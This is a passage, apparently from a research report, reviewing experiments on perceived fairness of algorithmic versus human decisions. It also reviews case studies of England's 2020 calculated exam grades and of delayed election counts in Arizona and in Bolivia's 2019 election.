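Chugunova and Luhan ran an online experiment, with real money, on 362 people from the University of Hamburg's laboratory pool. Participants earned tokens by luck in a virtual coin toss, by effort in counting zeros, and by talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The experimenters then paired them, and a third party could redistribute each pair's tokens. Some participants could choose whether this third party was an uninvolved person asked to be fair or an algorithm based on what 506 survey respondents had considered fair.

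Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time. To test whether participants feared a biased human, the researchers told some groups which of two paintings each person had preferred, a trivial fact that earlier experimenters had used to induce favouritism. The share choosing the algorithm was almost the same, at 64%, even among people whose taste differed from the decision-maker's. This casts doubt on the idea that people choose machines for their impartiality, though taste in paintings is a weak substitute for loyalty to a party or an ethnic group.

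Participants' enthusiasm faded when they saw what the third party had done. Those who experienced both kinds of decision-maker rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale. Across all the groups, the gap was 0.12 points and not statistically significant. Losing tokens lowered fairness ratings much more, by 0.72 points, and the drop was about the same whether a human or a machine had decided.

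The largest drop, 1.38 points, followed decisions that mixed principles of fairness, such as redistributing tokens earned by effort but not those won by luck. Participants tolerated a principle they disagreed with as long as the decision-maker applied it throughout. The algorithm mixed principles in 12% of its decisions and the humans in 5%, because its designers had made it settle each kind of token separately. People seldom see how a program treats others, but they can see a contradiction within their own case, and software can produce more of these contradictions than a person does.

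The participants' change of mind resembles what Tyler, Huo and Lind found with human procedures, which people choose by one standard and judge afterwards by another. A survey that asks citizens whether they would like a machine to decide may therefore overestimate how favourably they will view its decisions afterwards.

### Losing matters more than who decides

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) describes an experiment run in early 2019 with American MTurk workers and analyses 579 responses. The researchers told workers that the platform was testing an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which opens up better-paid work. Each worker learned how the designers had built the algorithm and how often it made mistakes about different groups, and then received a pass or a fail, which was in fact random. Half the workers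 saw error rates that were nearly equal across groups, while the other half saw biased ones, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men.

Failing the test lowered the fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while bias lowered it by 0.40. By these estimates, workers who passed a biased test rated it fairer than workers who failed an unbiased test rated theirs. Failing lowered the rating even among workers who had expected to fail. Ratings did not differ significantly between decisions made by the algorithm alone and those where staff then considered each case.

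Those two numbers matter for surveys of an automated system's users, because average approval can be high when most applicants pass, even if the system treats some groups badly.

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested outcomes, explanations and tasks together at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in Germany. They analysed data from 929 German adults, close to representative of the population in age, gender and education. Each took part in four simulations, in which an AI system allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places.

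In each scenario the participants first rated the task from 0, "entirely human", to 100, "entirely mechanical". They entered their preferences and waited while the system appeared to collect those of 40 other people. The researchers then showed them one of three levels of explanation:

- an empty screen with no explanation;
- a few sentences naming the factors that the AI had weighed, such as experience and preferred working style;
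- a longer technical account, with a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

Finally, an official message told the participants whether they had received the option they wanted. Each participant won in two scenarios and lost in two. The table gives the estimated effects on their ratings. All the ratings ran from 1 to 5 except the last, which ran from 1 to 7. The right-hand column shows the effect of rating the task one standard deviation (roughly 28 points out of 100) more mechanical.

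| Rating | Getting the preferred option | Seeing the task as more mechanical |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | +0.83 | +0.09 |
| Fairness of the outcome | +1.44 | +0.11 |
| Trust in the system | +0.65 | +0.08 |
| Acceptance | +0.69 | +0.13 |
| Intention to use the system | +0.86 | +0.13 |

Whether people won or lost was the strongest single predictor of every rating, including how fair they found the procedure, which was the same for winners and losers. The outcome's effect on acceptance was about five times that of the task.

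The task effect was small but consistent, and it came more from differences in individual opinion than from differences between the scenarios. All four scenarios averaged between 44 and 50 on the scale, and people disagreed widely about each. An agency therefore cannot assume that the public will see a task as mechanical because its engineers do. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already like AI may be more willing to call a task mechanical.

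Explanations made no overall difference. Esch and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without it. Values well above 1 are evidence for the effect, and values near 0 are evidence against it. The factors for the three levels of explanation were all close to 0. They had expected a short explanation to help losers in particular, in line with the fair process effect, but the data were evidence against that too.

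How mechanical the task seemed affected ratings of outcome fairness most among losers who had read the technical account, and had no clear effect among those who had read the short one. Perhaps seeing a diagram of a neural network reminds people who think a decision needs human judgement that a machine made the decision.

The texts explained how the system worked in general but not why each participant had lost, and nobody could object or correct an error, so these results do not show that explanations are useless. All the participants faced an AI system, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have reacted differently to a person.

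The same research group made that comparison in a field experiment. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, published online in March 2026) studied 329 students in 39 university courses who were each assigned a presentation or project topic. Lecturers told some classes that they would assign the topics themselves and told others that an AI would do it without them. The same simple matching algorithm actually assigned the topics in every class, and some lecturers paused for two or three minutes to make it believable that they were doing it.

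The label naming the decision-maker made no detectable difference to perceived fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage. For fairness the Bayes factor was 0.19, so the data were about five times more probable if the decision-maker did not matter than if it did. The label did not matter more to disappointed students, and telling a class that the process was fair had no effect. Students who liked their topic rated everything better, but the researchers asked students how favourable the result was instead of controlling it, so annoyance with the process may have influenced their answers.

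*When AI is Fairer Than Humans*, a 2025 set of three experiments with 1,880 Americans, reports that self-interest biased people's judgements of both AI and human decisions, but biased their judgements of AI slightly less, partly because they saw AI as having less of a mind. The weaker bias could mean that losers resent a machine less, that winners credit it less, or both. The students in Eichstätt showed no such difference in bias between AI and human decisions.

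For premise 3, the comparisons imply that replacing an official with software changes perceived fairness little by itself. Fairness ratings might fall by a fraction of a point if people think the decision needs human judgement, and rise by about as much if they think it is mechanical. An unfavourable decision lowers ratings several times more, whether an official or software makes it.

### Limits of the experiments

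Most of these studies used *vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary situations, so respondents did not actually lose a school place or have an asylum claim rejected. The MTurk workers who failed the qualification believed the result was real until the end of the study, and the Hamburg participants could lose money, though they earned only about €9 on average. The Eichstätt students were given real presentation topics, but getting a dull one is a small loss. The Eichstätt researchers suggest that the decision-maker might matter more when outcomes are very bad, but their data hardly covered such outcomes.

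People's picture of AI has also changed. Wang and colleagues and Starke and Lünich collected their data in 2019, and the studies by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach and by Chugunova and Luhan were circulating by 2022, before ChatGPT reached 100 million users. Respondents at that time probably imagined a scoring program that could not understand a letter from a claimant. Many people now use systems that can, which may have weakened the belief that machines cannot consider individual circumstances. The null result of the Eichstätt field experiment, which began in 2023, fits this explanation, but it could also be because assigning topics is a fairly mechanical task.

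None of the experiments tested a vote count. Adding up votes is almost entirely mechanical, but deciding whether a smudged figure is a 1 or a 7, or whether to reject a form with inconsistent totals, is closer to judgement. A party could welcome a machine for the addition but object to it for the doubtful forms. Respondents also formed their opinions alone and within minutes, whereas supporters of a losing candidate have weeks to talk to one another and listen to leaders who have a reason to blame the machine.

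## Explanation, appeal and a say in the decision

Since whether an official or software decides matters so little by itself, an agency that wants losers to accept its decisions may achieve more by changing the procedure around the software. European law already requires some of this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a company that lets software alone make decisions with significant effects on people must protect them, for example by letting them give their views, contest the decision or have a human intervene. The EU's later AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to ask for a meaningful explanation of the AI's role.

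These rules cover three features of a procedure. *Reasons* explain the decision to the person affected. An *appeal* lets that person demand a review by someone who can change the decision. *Voice*, or a say in the decision, usually comes before it is made.

An explanation, an appeal and a say in the decision could each help people who lose accept the outcome, by correcting errors or by showing respect. Suppose the program in the housing benefit case had read the wrong tax record. Reasons that mention the record let the claimant spot the mistake, an appeal gets the payment restored, and a phone call before the decision would have prevented the error. All three may also show that the office thinks it owes the claimant an answer. It matters which of these effects people respond to, because a token procedure can show respect without correcting anything. Research on human decision-makers found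 that having a say works in both ways.

### Reasons that mention the case

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how giving reasons affects people's views of a decision. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each read about three decisions by public authorities, on an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place close to home, and a graduate's application for a master's course in psychology. Some participants saw an official's signature on the decision, and others read that the process was entirely automated. They rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

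Some letters gave no reason, and the rest gave one of four kinds of reason. The table shows how much each kind raised the rating across all three cases, compared with giving no reason.

| Kind of reason | What the daycare letter told the mother | Gain when an official decided | Gain when software decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reference | The office followed the applicable regulations. | +0.39 | +0.30 |
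| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Cause in this case | None of the centres she chose has a free place. | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| What would have changed the result | She could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. | +0.74 | +1.10 |

Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped software more than officials. Software scored almost 0.6 points below an official when no reasons were given, but only about 0.2 below with a reason about the case, and for the master's course the gap almost disappeared. This fits the complaint that algorithms are reductionist, since a letter that discusses the applicant's own circumstances is some evidence that the software considered them.

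It also helps to explain why the general explanations in the Eichstätt simulations achieved nothing. However, participants there faced a simulated loss of their own, whereas these letters concerned someone else. A mother who has just failed to get a daycare place may be harder to satisfy than a stranger reading her letter.

Two findings should worry anyone who plans to rely on giving reasons. The reference to "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points even though it told the applicant nothing, so an office could get part of the benefit from a stock sentence. In the daycare case, participants thought the letter about full centres was fairer than the one about centres further away. Both were informative, but the second attributed the refusal to the mother's own choices.

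An agency can also publish its rule before it decides anything. Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2023), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems*, tested this with 148 people, mostly students, in a Munich laboratory. Players sent each other money, and in two of the three versions of the game an automated system graded them from A to E, marking down anyone who returned less than a fair share. Some graded players saw their score and the thresholds for each grade, while others saw only the grade. Players who knew the rule rated the system more legitimate (3.78 against 3.50 out of 5). Among players who did not know the rule, those who had a good experience thought the procedure much more just, but this link was weak and no longer significant among players who knew it.

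A government would hope for this result, in which people judge a procedure separately from the outcome it gave them. But each version had only about 50 players, and feeling controlled by the system made players less willing to comply, though only when they knew the rule. The players could also see that their own conduct had lowered their grade. By contrast, a claimant who loses money because of somebody else's tax record would learn from the published rule only that the office had applied it to the wrong facts.

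### Notices, audits and appeals

Governments and companies have favoured safeguards cheaper than an individual reply. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, compared several of them in nine online surveys of American MTurk workers, each with 384 to 538 respondents. Respondents read 20 to 30 short descriptions of automated decisions by companies, such as which songs to suggest, whom to hire and which insurance claims to pay. They rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate on a slider from −100 to +100.

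The safeguards were a notice that a computer program had made the decision, an *impact assessment* (the company's own study of the system's effects), a yearly outside audit for bias, a professional overseeing the system, and an appeal to a review board. Respondents rated the decision 25.5 on average when they read only about the decision, and 18.6 when they also read about a safeguard. Compared with the notice, ratings were 6.6 points lower for an impact assessment, 6.5 lower for a human overseer and 3.0 lower for an audit, but 4.5 higher for an appeal. Perhaps reading about an audit or an overseer reminds people that the system might go wrong, while an appeal also gives them something to do about it.

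The appeal mattered most when the decision went against someone.

| Average rating | No safeguard mentioned | Appeal available |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome for the person | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome for the person | −4 | 18 |

The gap between good and bad outcomes fell from 37 points to 18, much as the fair process effect predicts. The size of the gain is less certain, because the two columns come from separate surveys. In the survey where everyone read about both an outcome and a safeguard, the appeal scored about 8 points higher than a notice, averaged over good and bad outcomes. Respondents were again judging what happened to other people.

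An appeal did not make up for a decision made on grounds that people thought wrong. When the description said the program had partly used the person's race, a bad outcome scored −44 without an appeal and −33 with one. Even a good outcome scored −34, far below a bad outcome reached on ordinary grounds. Martin and Waldman conclude that lawmakers should limit what data algorithms may use, instead of relying on procedure.

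Their surveys cannot show why people like appeals. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* In their conjoint experiment, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers varied the systems' features at random, so the job seekers' choices reveal how much each feature mattered to them. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

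| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| Human review on request after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
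| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | +6.8 |

Job seekers did not want an appeal more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10%, though they should have if they valued appeals for correcting mistakes. Before seeing the data, the researchers had decided to treat changes of up to five percentage points as negligible. The changes in the value of an appeal and of a human evaluation were within three points, and those for audits and explanations were within five. The preference for human involvement seemed, if anything, a little weaker at the highest error rate.

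These job seekers were choosing in advance, when people usually care most about getting a good result, so the study had a good chance of detecting a wish to have errors corrected. It found no such wish, which suggests that people value an appeal partly for the standing it gives them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt acknowledge other explanations. Job seekers may doubt that an employer whose software makes so many mistakes would run a competent appeal, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The descriptions did not mention how often appeals succeed, how long they take or what they cost the applicant.

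By these estimates, an employer who cut wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% and removed the human from the decision would seem about as legitimate as before. The employer would not see the problem in its application numbers, because people apply even when they doubt the process. The job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 but their intention to apply to employers who use it at 3.24, and about 8% doubted its legitimacy but planned to apply anyway because they need work.

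### A say, followed by defeat

For *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues recruited a politically balanced sample of 181 Americans with work experience. The participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strong priority for domestic over foreign applicants. After each vote, the researchers told every participant that the majority had decided against their view, however they had voted.

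AI decided none of this. It first interviewed 90 of the participants by voice for about 45 minutes each, asking about their lives, work and opinions on the three topics. A language model then read each transcript, estimated how strongly the person would support each proposal, and picked out passages about relevant personal experience. Its estimates matched people's stated positions 82% of the time.

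The second part was an interactive display that some participants used between voting and learning the result. It showed the interviewees as small figures, arranged from left to right by how strongly the model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high support, listen to or read what each person had said, and guess how each would vote. On average, they opened about four profiles and listened to six minutes of recordings.

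The four groups of 42 to 48 people were:

- interview and display;
- interview only;
- display only;
- neither, so that participants simply voted and saw the result.

The display had the larger effect. Among people who had not given an interview, it raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers) and understanding of how the group had reached the decision by 0.77. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though the true effect could be close to zero. Participants' support for the proposals hardly changed.

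The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on their trust. It also seemed to weaken the display's effect on trust, which was 0.53 smaller among people who had given an interview, leaving a gain of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took defeat harder. That would be a problem for a government that planned to consult people at length and then overrule them. However, the interviewees had returned for a second session a week later, while the others were new recruits, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

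One interviewed participant who saw no display described trust that depended on the result: "when it fails, I question legitimacy". Others without the display called the process opaque or suspected that someone had rigged it. The comparison group received only the result and a line of justification, which is a low standard to beat. The display also combined several things, including other people's reasons, their recorded voices and a picture of where everyone stood. It may have worked mainly as an explanation, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of these parts.

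The stakes were low as well. Participants earned $10 an hour, and no real employer or government was going to act on the result, so they could promise to abide by an imaginary minimum wage without giving anything up. Each group also had fewer than 50 people. The experiment is best read as a sign that this approach is worth testing where people have something to lose.

The experiment by Fulay and colleagues also showed, unintentionally, how such a display can mislead. To ensure that every participant lost, the researchers chose which interviewees appeared, so that supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd mostly against it and opponents saw a crowd mostly in favour. This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but a dishonest official could do the same. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, then heard their own recorded voice among the profiles and concluded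 that the people in the display were genuine. They were, but the researchers had set the balance of opinion. MacCoun's warning about courtesy that reconciles people to bad outcomes applies strongly here, because the display persuaded people with authentic but misleading evidence.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. These included A levels, which English students take at about 18 and which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to grade students who had not taken an exam.

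Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and ranked the students within each grade. A statistical model then used the school's results in earlier years to predict how many of each grade it should receive in that subject. The model adjusted for any difference between the new students' previous exam results and those of earlier students. Students received the predicted grades in rank order.

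Suppose a school has 20 biology students and its past results predict two A* grades, the highest available. If the teachers had proposed five, the two students they ranked highest would keep theirs and the other three would drop to an A, however good their work. The teachers' ranking counted in full, but their proposed grades counted for little unless the group was small.

For groups of fewer than 15, the model gave more weight to teachers' grades, because no model can reliably predict results for so few people. Teachers' grades were generally optimistic, so this favoured students in small classes. Ofqual had simulated the rule on 2019 data and found that it would put the share of A* grades 7.8 percentage points above the prediction in Latin and 12.6 points above it in Russian.

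Ofqual had a serious reason for overruling teachers, whose grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day, and some schools had been more generous than others. Accepting the grades unchanged would have penalised students with teachers who graded strictly. In Leventhal's terms, Ofqual was defending consistency across schools.

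Students received their A-level results on 13 August. *Statistics body calls for exam results review*, in the trade publication Research Live, reported that the model had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by one grade or more. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. Both figures can be right, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Ofqual's tests of the model had a similar weakness. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model put more than 90% of the 2019 students within one grade of their real result, which Ofqual thought comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. That may be good accuracy for a statistical model, but a great many students could still miss their offers by one grade.

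Protests began at once, and on 17 August, four days after results day, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Every student instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

#### Reasons, appeals and voice in the 2020 grades

Students were given some reasons, but only general ones. Ofqual had presented the statistical model at a webinar on 21 July, according to its *Reflections on the Summer Symposium* (2020), and it published the full technical account on results day. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation later found, in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, that regulators had held back full details partly because time was short and partly because they feared worrying students and influencing the grades that teachers submitted.

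A letter about the individual case might have read, "Your teachers expected a B, but they ranked you fourteenth, and your school's past results allowed only twelve grades of B or above." The German experiment suggests that such a letter should help. But students would also have learned from it that their grade depended on how other people had done in earlier years. Martin and Waldman's respondents marked decisions down heavily for relying on an irrelevant factor, even one as harmless as the day of the week, so a clear explanation might have made the protests worse.

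The appeals process offered students little. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), a guide for schools and families, dealt separately with appeals against a final grade, against a teacher's grade or ranking, and against how the model worked. Appeals had to come from schools, mainly on the ground that someone had used the wrong data or made an administrative mistake. Students could not challenge a teacher's ranking simply because they disagreed with it. Shortly before results day the government promised appeals based on mock exams. Ofqual published the criteria on 15 August but withdrew them within hours.

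The Office for Statistics Regulation found that regulators had done little human checking of individual results before releasing them, and had expected appeals to deal with any problems. The model lowered roughly 290,000 A-level grades, if England issued about as many as in 2019 (733,015). No review board could have heard that many cases in the few weeks before university terms began.

Voice was the feature most completely missing. In a normal year students put their case through the exam, by supplying the evidence on which the examiner decides. Thibaut and Walker would have called this process control. In 2020 teachers spoke for the students, and Ofqual then used its model to overrule the teachers. Only some form of assessment could have given students a say, and the autumn exams Ofqual arranged came too late for most of that year's university places.

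A better appeals process or a say for students would probably not have saved the calculated grades. The model limited the number of high grades at each school, so some students had to lose out. If reviewers had regularly accepted the teachers' evidence, the national results would have moved towards the totals that Ofqual had rejected as implausibly high. The regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used somewhat different methods from England's, and the Office for Statistics Regulation notes that all four failed to win public confidence. The four cases are not independent, since protesters in one country could follow events in another, but they make it harder to blame any single flaw in England's procedure.

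The teachers' grades probably did much to undermine the formula's legitimacy. In an ordinary year, a student who does badly can blame only the exam. Once these students learned what their teachers had proposed, they could see that a formula had taken away a better grade, whereas people in Folger's account have to imagine the better outcome.

Many people also believed that the model had punished poorer students, and the Office for Statistics Regulation considers this belief a key cause of the anger. But the regulators' analyses found that gaps between social groups had not widened. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) adds that reductions at grades A and A* were larger for better-off students, while the reverse was true at lower grades. Ofqual had not discussed the issue widely before results day, and its statistics came out alongside newspaper stories about individual students.

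When teachers' grades replaced the calculated ones, students again received no reasons for their grades, had no say in them and still could not appeal against a teacher's judgement. Students with strict teachers remained at a disadvantage, which the model was meant to prevent. Yet the protests subsided. This may be partly because teachers knew the students they were grading, but the simpler explanation is that nobody's grade went down and a great many went up.

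## Whether faster results are more readily accepted

England's students received their calculated grades on the planned day in 2020, but this did not make the grades any more acceptable. In an election, however, waiting can create suspicion, because until the commission declares a result, people outside the counting centre cannot tell a slow count from one that somebody is altering. According to premise 1 of the case for automation, this delay is partly to blame for disputes, and according to premise 4, losers will accept a fast result more readily.

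The speed of an election result can refer to several stages. Voters wait some time after the polls close for the first figure, and usually much longer for the official declaration. Updates in between may come steadily or stop and start. A court or another body may then take days or months to settle any dispute. Electronic transmission mainly shortens the wait for the first figure. It may do little to speed up the declaration if the law requires officials to collect every paper form, and it does not speed up the courts.

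### What a six-day wait does to trust

*Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (Lockhart, Gaudette et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that delay does harm. In spring 2023 the researchers surveyed nearly 10,000 Americans online about Arizona's election for governor the previous November. All respondents read the date of the election and that the Democratic candidate had won. A random half also read, accurately, that news agencies, which normally announce the winner of an American election, had taken six days to do so.

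The researchers also chose half the respondents at random to watch a 40-second video before reading anything. Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, had made the video to explain why accurate results take time. Psychologists call this *prebunking*, because the explanation reaches people before a false claim does. The table shows how many in each group then said they trusted Arizona's election results "a lot" or "some".

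| | Not told about the delay | Told about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video first | 69.1% | 64.1% |

Learning about the delay lowered trust by 6.5 percentage points, so about one in ten people who would have trusted the results no longer did, even though nobody had mentioned fraud to them. The video raised trust by 2.4 points among people who did not read about the delay and by 3.9 points among those who did. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, so the video probably reassured people in general rather than specifically countering news of a delay. People who saw both messages still trusted the results slightly less than people who saw neither.

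Republicans were the losing side in Arizona, and the delay lowered their trust by 9.6 points, compared with 3.6 points for Democrats. The video also helped Republicans most, raising their trust by 7.5 points. This is consistent with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, in which losers usually react more strongly to how authorities behave. But prominent Republicans had been calling slow counts fraudulent since 2020, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing from that of those claims.

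The comparison group read nothing about timing, so the experiment did not compare a slow count with a fast one. Most respondents also lived outside Arizona and were judging an election that had ended months earlier. Still, the results support part of premise 1, because a delay made some people on the losing side more suspicious even without rumours. Lockhart and colleagues recommend removing avoidable delays, for example by letting officials process postal ballots before election day. Their results also suggest that explaining the delay, which costs little, can recover much of the lost trust without speeding up the count.

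### How an honest count can change leader

Publishing figures early carries a different risk, because the places that report first may not vote like the rest of the country. Suppose 600,000 people vote in cities and 400,000 in villages. Candidate A wins the cities 60% to 40%, and candidate B wins the villages 70% to 30%, so B wins overall by 520,000 votes to 480,000. The cities report first because they have a better phone signal.

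| City votes counted | Village votes counted | All votes counted | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 56% | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 75% | 90% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

A leads by five points with four-fifths of the votes counted, but loses by four. Nobody has altered a vote, but A's supporters may well ask how B won 70% of the last 200,000. If the commission publishes nothing between the second row and the last, they will see A go from leading to losing in a single update.

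Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, use the term *early-count mirage* for the illusion that an early lead will last unless somebody cheats. Which candidate gains from late-counted votes depends on local rules. In the American presidential election of 2020, Pennsylvania did not begin processing postal ballots, which tend to favour Democrats, until election day. Donald Trump led there for more than two days before Joe Biden overtook him. North Carolina processed its postal ballots in advance, so Biden led early in the evening and then lost the state. In Peru in 2021 the count moved left as rural votes arrived, then slightly right at the end as embassies' votes from abroad came in by diplomatic pouch.

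A misleading early lead may do particular harm because it surprises people. *Suspicious Minds*, a study of American presidential elections, uses a survey that asked people before and after the 2020 vote how accurate they thought the count was. People who had not expected to lose lowered their rating by about half a point more than people who had. These expectations formed before the election, but when a candidate leads at midnight and loses by morning, more people are probably surprised by the loss.

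Idrobo and colleagues see a trade-off for election commissions between publishing partial totals, which lets people follow the count, and waiting for a complete result, which avoids showing them a misleading early lead. Publishing partial totals does not always prevent a dispute. In Mexico in 2006, Andrés Manuel López Obrador lost by less than 0.6 points and thought it suspicious that his rival had taken the lead after only 26 polling booths and kept it. Political scientists later used simulations to show that even a race this close would not usually change leader many times.

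### Bolivia's interrupted count

Bolivia's presidential election of 20 October 2019 had an early partial total, a long gap without updates and a very narrow result. President Evo Morales was seeking a fourth consecutive term. Voters had refused to abolish term limits in a 2016 referendum, but a court then struck the limits down. According to the EU Election Expert Mission's *Bolivia 2019 Final Report*, 68% of Bolivians feared fraud before the vote, and mass opposition meetings had agreed not to accept a Morales victory.

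The electoral tribunal ran a fast preliminary count to build confidence. At each polling place, an operator photographed the results forms with a phone application and typed in the totals. Staff in La Paz retyped the totals from the photographs, and the system counted a form only if the two entries matched. A separate official count used the paper forms. To win without a run-off, Morales needed either a majority, or at least 40% of the vote with a lead of more than ten points.

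The tribunal had planned to stop publishing at about 80% of the preliminary results, so that people would not confuse them with the official results. The EU experts warned that stopping there could mislead people in a close race, and the tribunal then told parties and journalists that it would publish beyond that point. About three hours and 40 minutes after the polls closed, it published its first figures, from 83.8% of the votes. Morales led Carlos Mesa by 7.87 points, which meant a run-off, and two independent quick counts pointed the same way. Mesa announced there would be a second round. Morales claimed outright victory, saying the remaining votes were from rural areas and would favour him.

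The updates then stopped for almost 23 hours. When they resumed, Morales's lead was just under ten points, and 20 minutes later it was over ten. Officials gave contradictory reasons for the pause, saying that they had wanted to avoid confusion with the official count, that they had always planned to stop at 80%, and that there had been technical problems. The tribunal's vice-president resigned over the decision. Protesters set fire to election offices in several cities, and in Potosí the flames destroyed more than 200 results forms. On 25 October the tribunal declared Morales the winner by 10.57 points.

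*On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024) reports that prosecutors, with help from international experts, eventually traced the interruption to a series of technical errors. That finding came years too late to calm anyone, and the EU experts thought the tribunal's decisions, and its failure to explain them, had damaged trust in the results beyond repair.

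### The audit and the statistical reply

The Organization of American States (OAS), a body of governments from across the Americas, had observers at the election. The day after the vote, it expressed "deep concern and surprise" at how sharply the preliminary results had shifted and said the shift was hard to explain. The Bolivian government invited it to carry out an audit and agreed to be bound by the findings. On 10 November the OAS recommended a new election. Morales agreed, but resigned the same day after the head of the armed forces suggested he do so. He then fled to Mexico. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had reported 25 deaths in the unrest by the time the EU experts finished their work.

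The final audit claimed that Morales had crossed the ten-point line only because of a "massive and unexplainable surge" in the last 5% of the preliminary count. A late rise in his lead was not remarkable by itself. He led by 7.87 points after 83.8% of the votes, so he needed to win the remaining votes by about 21 points to reach a ten-point lead overall. Idrobo and colleagues found that Morales was almost level with Mesa on the forms operators sent in at the start of the evening and about 40 points ahead on the last ones.

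The researchers give an ordinary explanation for the trend. Bolivia chooses its polling staff at random from the voters at each booth, so staff tend to have about as much schooling as their neighbours. Better-educated staff probably count and fill in forms slightly faster, and better-educated voters were less likely to support Morales. Because nearly all the forms arrived within a few hours, a ten-minute delay could move a booth from the 36th percentile of arrivals to the 46th. When they adjusted for education, rurality and region, most of the trend disappeared.

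The overnight pause could also produce a sudden jump in Morales's share. Suppose ten forms arrive and his share rises by five points with each one, from 20% on the first to 65% on the last. Staff check the first five in order, ending at 40%, and stop for the night. In the morning they draw the other five in random order, as the Bolivian system did with waiting forms. The next form they check will show 55% on average, instead of the 45% it would have shown without the pause.

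The OAS, however, claimed to have found a jump in support at the point where staff had checked 95% of the forms, a few minutes before the pause. Its graph averaged nearby forms separately on either side of that point, a method that can show a jump where the trend is smooth. If support rises by one point per form, from 41% to 50% over the ten forms before the point and from 51% to 60% over the ten after it, the averages are 45.5% and 55.5%, which looks like a jump of ten points. Idrobo and colleagues used a method that allows for a slope on each side and estimated a jump of 2.7 points, with a margin of error running from a fall of 4.4 to a rise of 7.3. The data therefore gave no good evidence of a jump.

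The OAS had also reported a striking late rise in the slower, official count. The rise came from sorting the times alphabetically, which put 7:01 p.m. directly after 7:01 a.m. Another researcher, David Rosnick, spotted the mistake after the OAS posted its data and code.

Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* defends the OAS by comparing polling stations on either side of the 95% mark in six of Bolivia's nine regions. It argues that results after the mark broke sharply with the trend just before it. Comparing averages has the same weakness as the OAS graph if support for Morales was already rising. Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover compared the 2019 results with the 2016 referendum and attributed 2.88 points of Morales's margin to fraud. Removing those points would have been more than enough to force a run-off. Idrobo and colleagues reply that there is no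 reason to expect votes to arrive in the same pattern both times, especially if the political divide between town and country had widened.

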